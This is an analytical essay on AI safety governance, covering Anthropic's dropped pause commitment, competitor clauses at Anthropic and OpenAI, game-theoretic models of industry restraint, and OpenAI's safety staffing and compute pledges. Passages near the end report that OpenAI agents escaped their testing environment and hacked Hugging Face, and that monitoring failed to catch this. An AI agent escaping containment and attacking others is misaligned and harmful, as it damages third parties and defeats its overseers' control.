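Anthropic's main argument is that the total danger from AI depends on every developer, so one company's pause may achieve little. In version 3.0 it argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In terms of the illustration, this would make the safety benefit of a lone pause small or even negative. The company acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

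An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

Anthropic gave three more specific reasons when it announced version 3.0. One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its results on biological weapons were too inconclusive to do that.

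The old rule still worked inside the company despite its ambiguity. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise, as it did before introducing its ASL-3 safeguards. So ambiguity better explains why the policy failed to persuade outsiders than why Anthropic couldn't follow it. The ambiguity also made a pause more likely, because the company could have to add stronger safeguards before anyone had proved they were necessary.

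Anthropic also cited slow action by governments, which it had counted on to help with the most difficult safeguards. It said that policymakers had shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth, and that there had been little progress on safety at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic credited its policy with helping to inspire laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but those laws don't provide help with the most difficult safeguards.

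The remaining reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation, which described its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, for its own most demanding thresholds, so the RAND quotation doesn't show that the next step was impossible.

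Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found such a quiet weakening much harder to notice.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky explains the change somewhat differently. He worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He regards the poor prospects for regulation as nothing new and presents the rewrite mainly as a way to fix design flaws. In his view, these policies were meant mainly to push companies into building safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about risks, rather than to produce a voluntary pause.

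Karnofsky's most important argument is that the pause commitment put pressure on risk assessment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something nearly as drastic. Staff who assessed the models therefore knew that their conclusions could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to find that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

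In the illustration's terms, this describes a high q and a very large D. It equally supports the claim that the old policy distorted judgment and the suspicion that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it was about to become burdensome. It also gives readers a reason to re-examine assessments made while the old policy was in force.

Such pressure can be relieved by removing the consequence or by having someone independent make the assessment. Karnofsky wants outside review but thinks it is too new to require at every level. Few organisations have the expertise, and many people in the field have ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic would also find it hard to respond in public if a reviewer made unfair claims about confidential matters. These are good reasons not to make a reviewer's judgment binding at once, but weaker reasons to wait until a very high capability level before requiring any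 review. Karnofsky himself would have liked the requirement to start somewhat earlier.

He also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and draws on three experiences at Anthropic. One of these, protection against jailbreaks, was a success. It needed help from the people who run the company's systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block, decide on exemptions, and work with the partners that sell access to Claude. The policy gave them a common goal that they might otherwise have ignored.

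Results on security were more mixed, partly because employees disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even from skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without some of its most demanding measures. The ASL-4 goals seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

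The pattern fits Karnofsky's argument, but it comes from one insider at one company. The successful case also involved the threat of a pause, since the ASL-3 safeguards were a condition for releasing certain models, so it doesn't show that a public goal would work as well without that threat. Karnofsky accepts that this is an open question. He believes most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly declared the goal, and that embarrassment and performance reviews will still provide much of it. thezvi expects less pressure, arguing that such goals do little to constrain a company that has decided not to meet them.

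### Why withdraw early?

Besides keeping the promise or dropping it today, the developer in the illustration could wait and drop it only if it starts to bind. If withdrawal loses the developer 20 whenever it happens and q is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is only 10. A purely self-interested developer would wait, so early withdrawal needs a further explanation.

A company might withdraw a promise early because withdrawing it late would do more harm. If a last-minute withdrawal would do 60 units of harm and there is a one-in-two chance of needing it, the expected harm of waiting is 30, which is more than the 20 from withdrawing now. The promise might also do some harm every day it stays in force. Karnofsky thinks a company that drops its promise just as it begins to bind would teach others that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. He also believes the old policy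 was distorting priorities and risk assessments every day.

He considered writing the new policy and keeping it in reserve until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He didn't think this would have been clearly wrong, but it would have given employees two incompatible sets of goals. He also doubted that using the clause would cause the public alarm some people expected, because the evidence was likely to be ambiguous.

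He and critics such as thezvi partly agree, at least on the timing. The disadvantage of changing early is that nobody will now see a clear moment of decision. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by thezvi, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

A deeper disagreement is about what a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved. Karnofsky thinks that in the conditions of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a company in the lead can propose a truce more credibly than one that has fallen behind. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have spurred others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which a company admits the risk is unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead.

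Neither side gave an example of a leading developer stopping for this reason. The signal would be credible because the developer would give something up to send it, but competitors and governments might not respond. Karnofsky does not rule out a lone pause in the future. He has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but he doubts that anyone can turn them into a reliable rule.

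### Did people have reason to think the promise was binding?

The critics' strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own employees. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the commitment in bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. He says they also told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

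Hubinger answers that he was describing how clear the policy's lines were, and never claimed they couldn't move. He also says that the strategy always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, and that people should now have less confidence in it. His defence fits the words of that exchange, but it doesn't account for the other conversations Habryka describes or for Anthropic's own phrase "binding constraints".

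Drake Thomas, as quoted by thezvi, concedes that much of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they now appear. He calls this poor judgment that deserves criticism, and includes himself in that criticism. His admission is credible because he is an employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, so he has little reason to exaggerate how firm the earlier commitments sounded.

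It is harder to establish how much people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by thezvi, says that Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss criticism, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. Karnofsky accepts that such complaints are probably partly true, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. His request for details is reasonable, though private conversations about jobs rarely leave a public record.

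Anthropic had disappointed some critics before. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that when that assurance lapsed, the scaling policy replaced it as the reason to trust the company. thezvi acknowledges that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but argues that it knew people believed this and did not correct them. Habryka would now like employees to stop using the word "committed" and to say that the company is "intending" to publish its Risk Reports.

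### Should breaking the promise carry a cost?

Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the policy. Habryka calls the old version "obviously unworkable" and agrees with abandoning it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable. These views are compatible because someone can be right to break a promise and still owe something to those who relied on it.

Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that looser commitments are worse. thezvi replies that public anger was what enforced the old commitments. In the illustration, that anger is a large part of W. If critics dropped their presumption, W would fall for bad revisions as well as good ones, because outsiders often lack the information to tell them apart.

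Making promises hard to withdraw can also protect bad rules and discourage companies from promising anything. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how people would treat later changes. His experience suggests that this promise was hard to withdraw, since the change took about a year to get through, but that didn't prevent the withdrawal.

The withdrawal may have influenced other developers. thezvi argues that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic made it easier for others to refuse burdensome precautions. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so little was lost by admitting it. If he is right, the old promises gave false comfort. His prediction could also be self-fulfilling, because a company has less reason to keep a promise when it expects every rival to break theirs.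 However, OpenAI had already loosened its commitments in April 2025, when it gave itself room to respond to less careful rivals.

Critics also question whether Anthropic can treat the political climate as beyond its control. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by thezvi, argues that the company should help create the political will it says is missing by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should push harder for regulation, and they think its efforts have lagged behind. The new policy helps a little by setting out publicly what Anthropic thinks every developer should have to show.

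### A mixed verdict from two governance researchers

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more favourable as they studied it. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. This worries them less than it otherwise would, because they already doubted that the company would pause.

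They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose, of dropping the promise, explaining why and adding new measures.

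But their objection to the escape clause also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic may still justify a decision by arguing that its models add little to the danger from others. The new policy makes this argument more visible and sometimes requires extra approval for it, but Anthropic still has an incentive to make it.

Anthropic also had other options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level, or kept a narrower pause commitment, limited to safeguards it had shown it could build. They note that it is now unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what its rivals do.

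### Learning or convenience

Whether Anthropic was learning depends partly on what it already knew in 2023. It can't have discovered in 2026 that the highest safeguards would be hard to achieve alone, because it says it recognised this from the start and hoped governments would help. The disappointing response from governments and the ambiguity of the tests are more plausible lessons. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by thezvi, says the company "misjudged what the environment would look like".

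Anthropic's internal forecasts would be better evidence. Under the first version, the company had to estimate before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next safety level, and these estimates would show how q changed over time. Learning would be the better explanation if staff identified the design flaws while a pause still seemed remote, and convenience would be if the case for change gained support only as the forecasts rose. The public dates don't settle the matter. Karnofsky began his campaign a year before the change, and three months before the ASL-3 safeguards came into force, but the company's leaders may already have expected the higher levels to arrive soon.

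Financial records would also help. Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Cash reserves set aside for a pause, or contracts that allowed for a delay, would suggest that it meant to keep its promise. If it made no such preparations, a pause was never a realistic option, whatever the company learned later.

Karnofsky's lesson about unachievable goals is a good reason to drop the pause commitment for the highest levels, but a weaker one to drop it for the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had built at reasonable cost. Keeping the commitment there would have constrained Anthropic little unless those safeguards failed. Anthropic removed it altogether, which counts somewhat against the view that the company was only acting on what it had learned, although it fits Karnofsky's broader doubts about rigid rules.

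thezvi has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurts the company. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is relevant, but it shows what the company will do voluntarily, while the old promise was meant for times when it would not want to pause.

The two explanations can also both be true. People seldom look closely at a promise that requires nothing of them yet, so a developer may notice real flaws in a commitment only when it is about to apply. Those flaws deserve to be considered on their merits, but the developer is then a poor judge of whether they justify dropping the commitment or only repairing it.

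## How commitments depend on what competitors do

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because pausing alone might achieve little while its rivals carried on. Its policy still contains competitor clauses, which are provisions that depend on what rivals do, and so does OpenAI's. A weakening clause allows a company to lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. A matching clause commits a company to try to equal a rival's better safeguards.

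### The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic lists three clauses in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, and all three can only raise its safeguards. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* can only lower safeguards. It covers models with High capability, which significantly increases existing dangers of severe harm, or Critical capability, which creates a new kind of danger. Each company also has a less conspicuous provision for considering rivals' conduct in its ordinary decisions.

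| Provision | Trigger | Who judges | Required disclosure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Up: it delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Up: it must "meet or exceed" their overall risk reduction, and delays until it does |
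| Anthropic: general upleveling | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | None specific to the clause | Up: "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Anthropic: marginal risk | It thinks industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if the comparison plays a major role | What it knows about rivals, how that affected its assessment, the benefits, and its efforts to encourage regulation | Permits it to go ahead |
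| OpenAI: marginal risk | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" it | A public acknowledgement, and information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger | Down, in that area of capability, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| OpenAI: baseline risk | Rivals have deployed models past its thresholds | Safety Advisory Group, then the company's leadership | No separate announcement, only the usual reporting on major releases | Could lower the level of safeguards that counts as sufficient |

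Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for its "in the lead" clause to apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If "soon" includes the next few months, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. Delay also shrinks the lead, so a company that is six months ahead has at most about six months to improve its safeguards before the clause stops applying.

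The "careful rivals" clause has a different weakness, because it stops applying if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, and only two of three other developers with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained, neither clause requires Anthropic to delay. Yet Anthropic gave this kind of situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

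The upleveling clause applies most widely, because it covers any level of capability and requires only one rival to have a better measure. Williams and Freund call it a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. Its main limit is that it depends on comparing costs. Anthropic would have to know what a rival spent to build a safeguard, and rivals have little reason to publish that.

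Karnofsky expects the three clauses to do little good or harm. He sees them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He thinks it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or how capable their unreleased models are. He opposed a stronger version, in which Anthropic would pause unless it had positive evidence that its rivals were taking some precaution, because it could force a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. But he thinks that if every company shared strong evidence of its own safety, publicly or privately, clauses like these could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom.

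Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. But the clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival that triggered it, so two companies with the same clause couldn't use it to take turns undercutting each other's safeguards. One of them would first have to weaken its safeguards for some other reason.

A careless third company could still lead both companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose the two have safeguards at level 10 on an invented scale, and the third releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 3. Both could drop to level 4 and remain more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but it becomes easier to meet as the third company's conduct gets worse. If anyone can already get dangerous help from that company's model, weaker safeguards elsewhere add less to the total danger.

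The two companies also have different defaults when they are unsure what rivals are doing. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and can lower them only after confirming that a rival has been careless. Anthropic starts from a more modest plan, and these clauses require more of it only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. Rivals' safeguards are hard to observe, so this difference may matter more than whether a clause allows a company to do less or requires it to do more.

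OpenAI's baseline provision weakens that protection somewhat. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' deployed models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model because similar models are already available, without using the formal clause or making the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

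### Why the same promises can hold or collapse

When companies' safety commitments depend on those of their competitors, more than one outcome can be stable, in the sense that no company gains by changing course alone. Companies may all keep their safeguards because each expects the others to, or they may all drop them because each expects the others to and thinks that being the exception would put it at too great a disadvantage.

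This depends on what the companies want, as a game between two firms illustrates. The numbers are invented, and each is the value of an outcome to one firm, counting both its profits and whatever it cares about in safety.

| The firm's preferences | Both keep safeguards | It alone drops them | It alone keeps them | Both drop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers shared restraint | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
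| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefers the race | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Only a firm that prefers shared restraint has a reason to match whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its safeguards, the firm does better by keeping its own (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if the rival drops them, the firm does better by dropping its own too (2 rather than 0). Two such firms can end up in either stable outcome, with both keeping their safeguards or both dropping them.

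Which outcome the firms reach depends on what each believes the other will do. Let p be a firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep its safeguards. Keeping its own is worth 4p on average, and dropping them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so keeping is better when p is above two-thirds. A firm that would much prefer that both keep their safeguards will still drop its own if it is only 60% confident that its rival will keep them.

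A mistake alone can move both firms from the good outcome to the bad one. If one firm wrongly concludes that its rival has cut corners, it drops its own safeguards. The rival sees this and drops its safeguards too. Each firm is then right that the other has cut corners, and neither gains by restoring its safeguards alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by dropping its safeguards, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither dropped them. A weakening clause can help by acting as a threat. Suppose the game is repeated every year and the rival responds to a drop by dropping its own safeguards a year later. The firm that drops first gets a payoff of 5 in the first year and 2 in the second, for a total of 7, while shared restraint would give it 8. The threat therefore makes restraint worthwhile if rivals notice a drop quickly, but it fails if one year's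 advantage is enough to win the race for good.

Some safeguards are also less demanding when everyone adopts them. Anthropic recommends securing model weights against the strongest plausible thieves who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to guard their weights against one another. If the regime covered all the strongest potential thieves, each developer could meet the recommendation with less security than it would need without the regime.

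### How often would something trigger a clause?

Even if every company prefers restraint, a large group of them gives many chances for something to go wrong. In an invented example, five firms have weakening clauses, and each firm has an independent 10% chance every year of giving its rivals cause to invoke theirs. Over three years there are fifteen such chances. The probability that nothing triggers a clause is:

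0.9^15 ≈ 0.21

So the chance of getting through three years without a trigger is only about 21%. If the yearly risk from each firm is 2%, the chance is 0.98^15, or about 74%. These chances fall as the number of firms grows, to about 2% and 48% with twelve firms, roughly the number that have safety frameworks.

Better information alone could account for the difference between 10% and 2%. If a firm cuts corners in 2% of years, and rivals wrongly believe it has done so in another 8%, reliable inspection would raise the chance of three quiet years in a row from 21% to 74%, even if no firm behaved better.

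Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of a trigger. Companies face the same investors and customers and use much of the same technology, so they may lapse at the same time. If all five always lapsed in the same years, the chance of avoiding a trigger would be 0.9^3, or about 73%, although any year with a lapse would then involve all five. A trigger also doesn't oblige anyone to weaken their commitments, since OpenAI's clause only permits it to do so.

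InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that developers who take more precautions don't fall behind.

As part of this proposal, OpenAI suggested basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Rivals would find safeguards even harder to compare than model abilities, because the strength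 of safeguards depends on details that companies keep secret for security reasons.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky strongly rejects that description of the race. He believes that if one company paused alone, some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doesn't see the race in general as a coordination problem, and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down along with Anthropic.

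A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of someone else's pause, so this observation alone doesn't establish his point. His point also requires that these companies would refuse a deal in which everyone stopped. They would then belong in the last row of the table, where a firm prefers an open race to shared restraint. No conditional promise could change such a firm's behaviour, and only outside enforcement could stop it.

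Anthropic's own policy instead attributes the change in its approach to a "collective action problem", and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. OpenAI similarly argued in September 2026 that international standards would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On this view, the companies mostly want the same thing but lack a way to rely on one another.

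The remedy depends on which view is right. If the problem is trust, shared measurements and inspections could be enough to keep all firms at the better outcome. If some firms prefer to race, better information will only confirm the others' fears. OpenAI has an interest in treating the problem as one of trust, since common standards would also bind its competitors. Anthropic had an interest in the view that some firms prefer to race when it was giving up a promise to act even if its competitors did not.

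Recent events offer some evidence against the bleakest view. OpenAI paused its most advanced training without any assurance about its rivals, and in November Anthropic delayed its own next training run instead of using the whole gap to get ahead. But both companies are at the frontier, and Karnofsky's argument is about companies behind it. A better test would be whether those companies accept binding limits that outsiders can check, because they can publicly support a slower pace while giving up very little.

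### Did frameworks spread by imitation?

Safety frameworks spread from one company in September 2023 to about a dozen by early 2026, which looks like strong evidence that companies copy good practice. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, is dated 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's came out. In it, OpenAI (2023) credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches.

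That is unusually direct evidence, because companies seldom credit a competitor. But in the same passage OpenAI described its framework as another way to meet the White House commitments of July 2023, which Anthropic had also made. OpenAI thus pointed to both imitation, where one company acts because another did, and common pressure, where both respond to the same outside cause.

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 put much more pressure on all the companies to adopt safety frameworks, so adoption after that date is weak evidence by itself that they copied a competitor. The pledge explains why companies such as xAI published something, and when. Anthropic's example may still explain the form of what they published, since Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy.

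A shared feature is better evidence of imitation when no pledge or law requires it. If a rival adopted Anthropic's upleveling clause or its Frontier Safety Roadmap, imitation would be the most natural explanation. Separate legal documents are much weaker evidence. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Because the two companies are subject to the same laws, they would probably have produced these documents even if neither had seen the other's.

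In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this echoed the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. It also notes that the update followed growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July. OpenAI already had a Model Spec by February 2025, so at most it borrowed a way of organising it from Anthropic. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's example or the scrutiny influenced the update more.

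Karnofsky used to hope that AI companies would compete over the text of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do good work in practice, and others to feel pressure to match the parts that outsiders can see. If he is right, a good Risk Report may influence rivals more than a demanding policy clause.

### What rivals did after Anthropic's rewrite

OpenAI's record in the nine months after version 3.0 gives little support to Williams and Freund's fear that rivals would use that version as an excuse to weaken their own promises, particularly on pausing deployment. In May 2026 the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. OpenAI therefore kept the kind of requirement that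 Anthropic had just given up, though the framework has its own clause for careless rivals.

OpenAI then became stricter. In August it strengthened its monitoring and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training frontier models without live internet access, requiring safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. It accepted that these requirements slow its releases.

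OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, so they shouldn't be credited to Anthropic's example. Safety cases also aren't specific to Anthropic, which had drawn on established safety-case methods in 2024. One company's record can't rule out the effect that Williams and Freund feared. Without the incident, OpenAI might have followed Anthropic in the other direction. It could also still widen, narrow or remove its competitor clause when it rewrites its framework.

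No developer is known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, since it would have to acknowledge doing so publicly. It is much weaker evidence that competition hasn't affected safeguards, because the baseline provision requires no separate announcement.

A company can also weaken its commitments because of competition without using an escape clause. Anthropic rewrote its policy based on a forecast about its rivals, instead of waiting for a careless rival to trigger the clause in the old version. A requirement to confirm a rival's conduct before using such a clause does not restrain a company that can change the policy first.

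## What happens to safety teams, computing budgets and testing time

A developer can reduce its safety work without changing its published policy, simply by leaving a post empty or refusing a team's request for chips. Most of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from former employees, leaked memos and occasional company announcements. OpenAI has the fullest public record, partly because it once made a resource pledge with a specific figure.

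### Measures that can disagree

The table follows an invented company through two years of rapid growth.

| Measure | At the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 50 | 120 | More than doubles |
| All employees | 500 | 4,000 | Eight times as many |
| Safety staff share | 10% | 3% | Down 70% |
| Computing power for safety | 10 of 100 units | 60 of 2,000 units | Six times as much |
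| Safety's share of computing power | 10% | 3% | Down 70% |
| Computing power per safety employee | 0.2 units | 0.5 units | Up 150% |
| Major models released in a year | 2 | 12 | Six times as many |
| Safety staff per model | 25 | 10 | Down 60% |
| Testing time per model | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | Down 70% |

Each safety employee now has two and a half times as much computing power as before, even though safety's share of both staff and chips has fallen from 10% to 3%. The company would have needed 400 safety employees instead of 120 to keep the staff share at 10%.

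If all 120 employees are testers, the fall from 25 people per model to 10 is the figure to worry about, because each new model needs its own tests. The fall matters less if they are researchers, because a method for detecting deception in one model may work on the next ten.

Seniority and reporting lines are harder to quantify. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can argue against a launch date directly with the person who sets it. One who reports to the head of research may hear about a risky training run months earlier, but has to persuade the person in charge of the model to delay it.

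### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Its task was to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, contains two versions of the computing pledge. In the opening lines, the company dedicated 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Later in the announcement, it spread the 20% over four years and assigned it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on. Under the second version, computing power that another team used for the same problem would also count toward the 20%.

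Both wordings refer to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge didn't grow with the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The next table applies these readings to an invented company that starts with 100 units of computing power a year and doubles its total annually. The percentages are shares of each year's total.

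| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety research would have only a small share of OpenAI's total computing power by the end. Anyone who took the announcement to promise a fifth of that power every year expected far more than it offered.

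Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

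The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, which left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI never really began to carry out the pledge, and the boardroom dispute can't explain why.

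Kahn's sources, who had all been close to the team, were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

It is less clear that OpenAI had broken the pledge by then. If it owed 20% every year, it had almost certainly fallen short. On either of the slower readings, low spending after ten months proves little, because more than three years remained. The refused requests and the closure of the team are stronger evidence that the company didn't intend to deliver. OpenAI could in principle still spend the promised amount on the problem before the four years end in July 2027, though that amount would be a much smaller share of its resources than in 2023. It doesn't appear to have published how much it has spent so far.

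The roughly 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system measures something different from the company's 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the overhead applies only to the work the system covers. If the system covered half of OpenAI's computing work, it would add 10% to the total, and monitoring would take about 9% of everything the company then used (10 ÷ 110). The monitors also watch OpenAI's current models, whereas the pledge was for research on future ones, so a company could run such monitors and still neglect that research.

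OpenAI has also said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that it is "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene quickly when models misbehave. It gave no amount. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. No court has tested that allegation, but the complaint also cites OpenAI's own claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. OpenAI's spending on monitoring before July was therefore not enough to catch an attack by hundreds of agents.

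### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within days of the team's leaders leaving and has reorganised its safety work several times since. Most of the dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Kahn.

| Date | Change | What happened to the staff | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes | OpenAI reassigns about 25 people | It will put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theory about future ones |
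| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns | Other teams absorb them | It supports Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes after 16 months | OpenAI reassigns them, and the leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" | Routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese | The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, leaves | Safety staff will have an earlier and more direct role in decisions |
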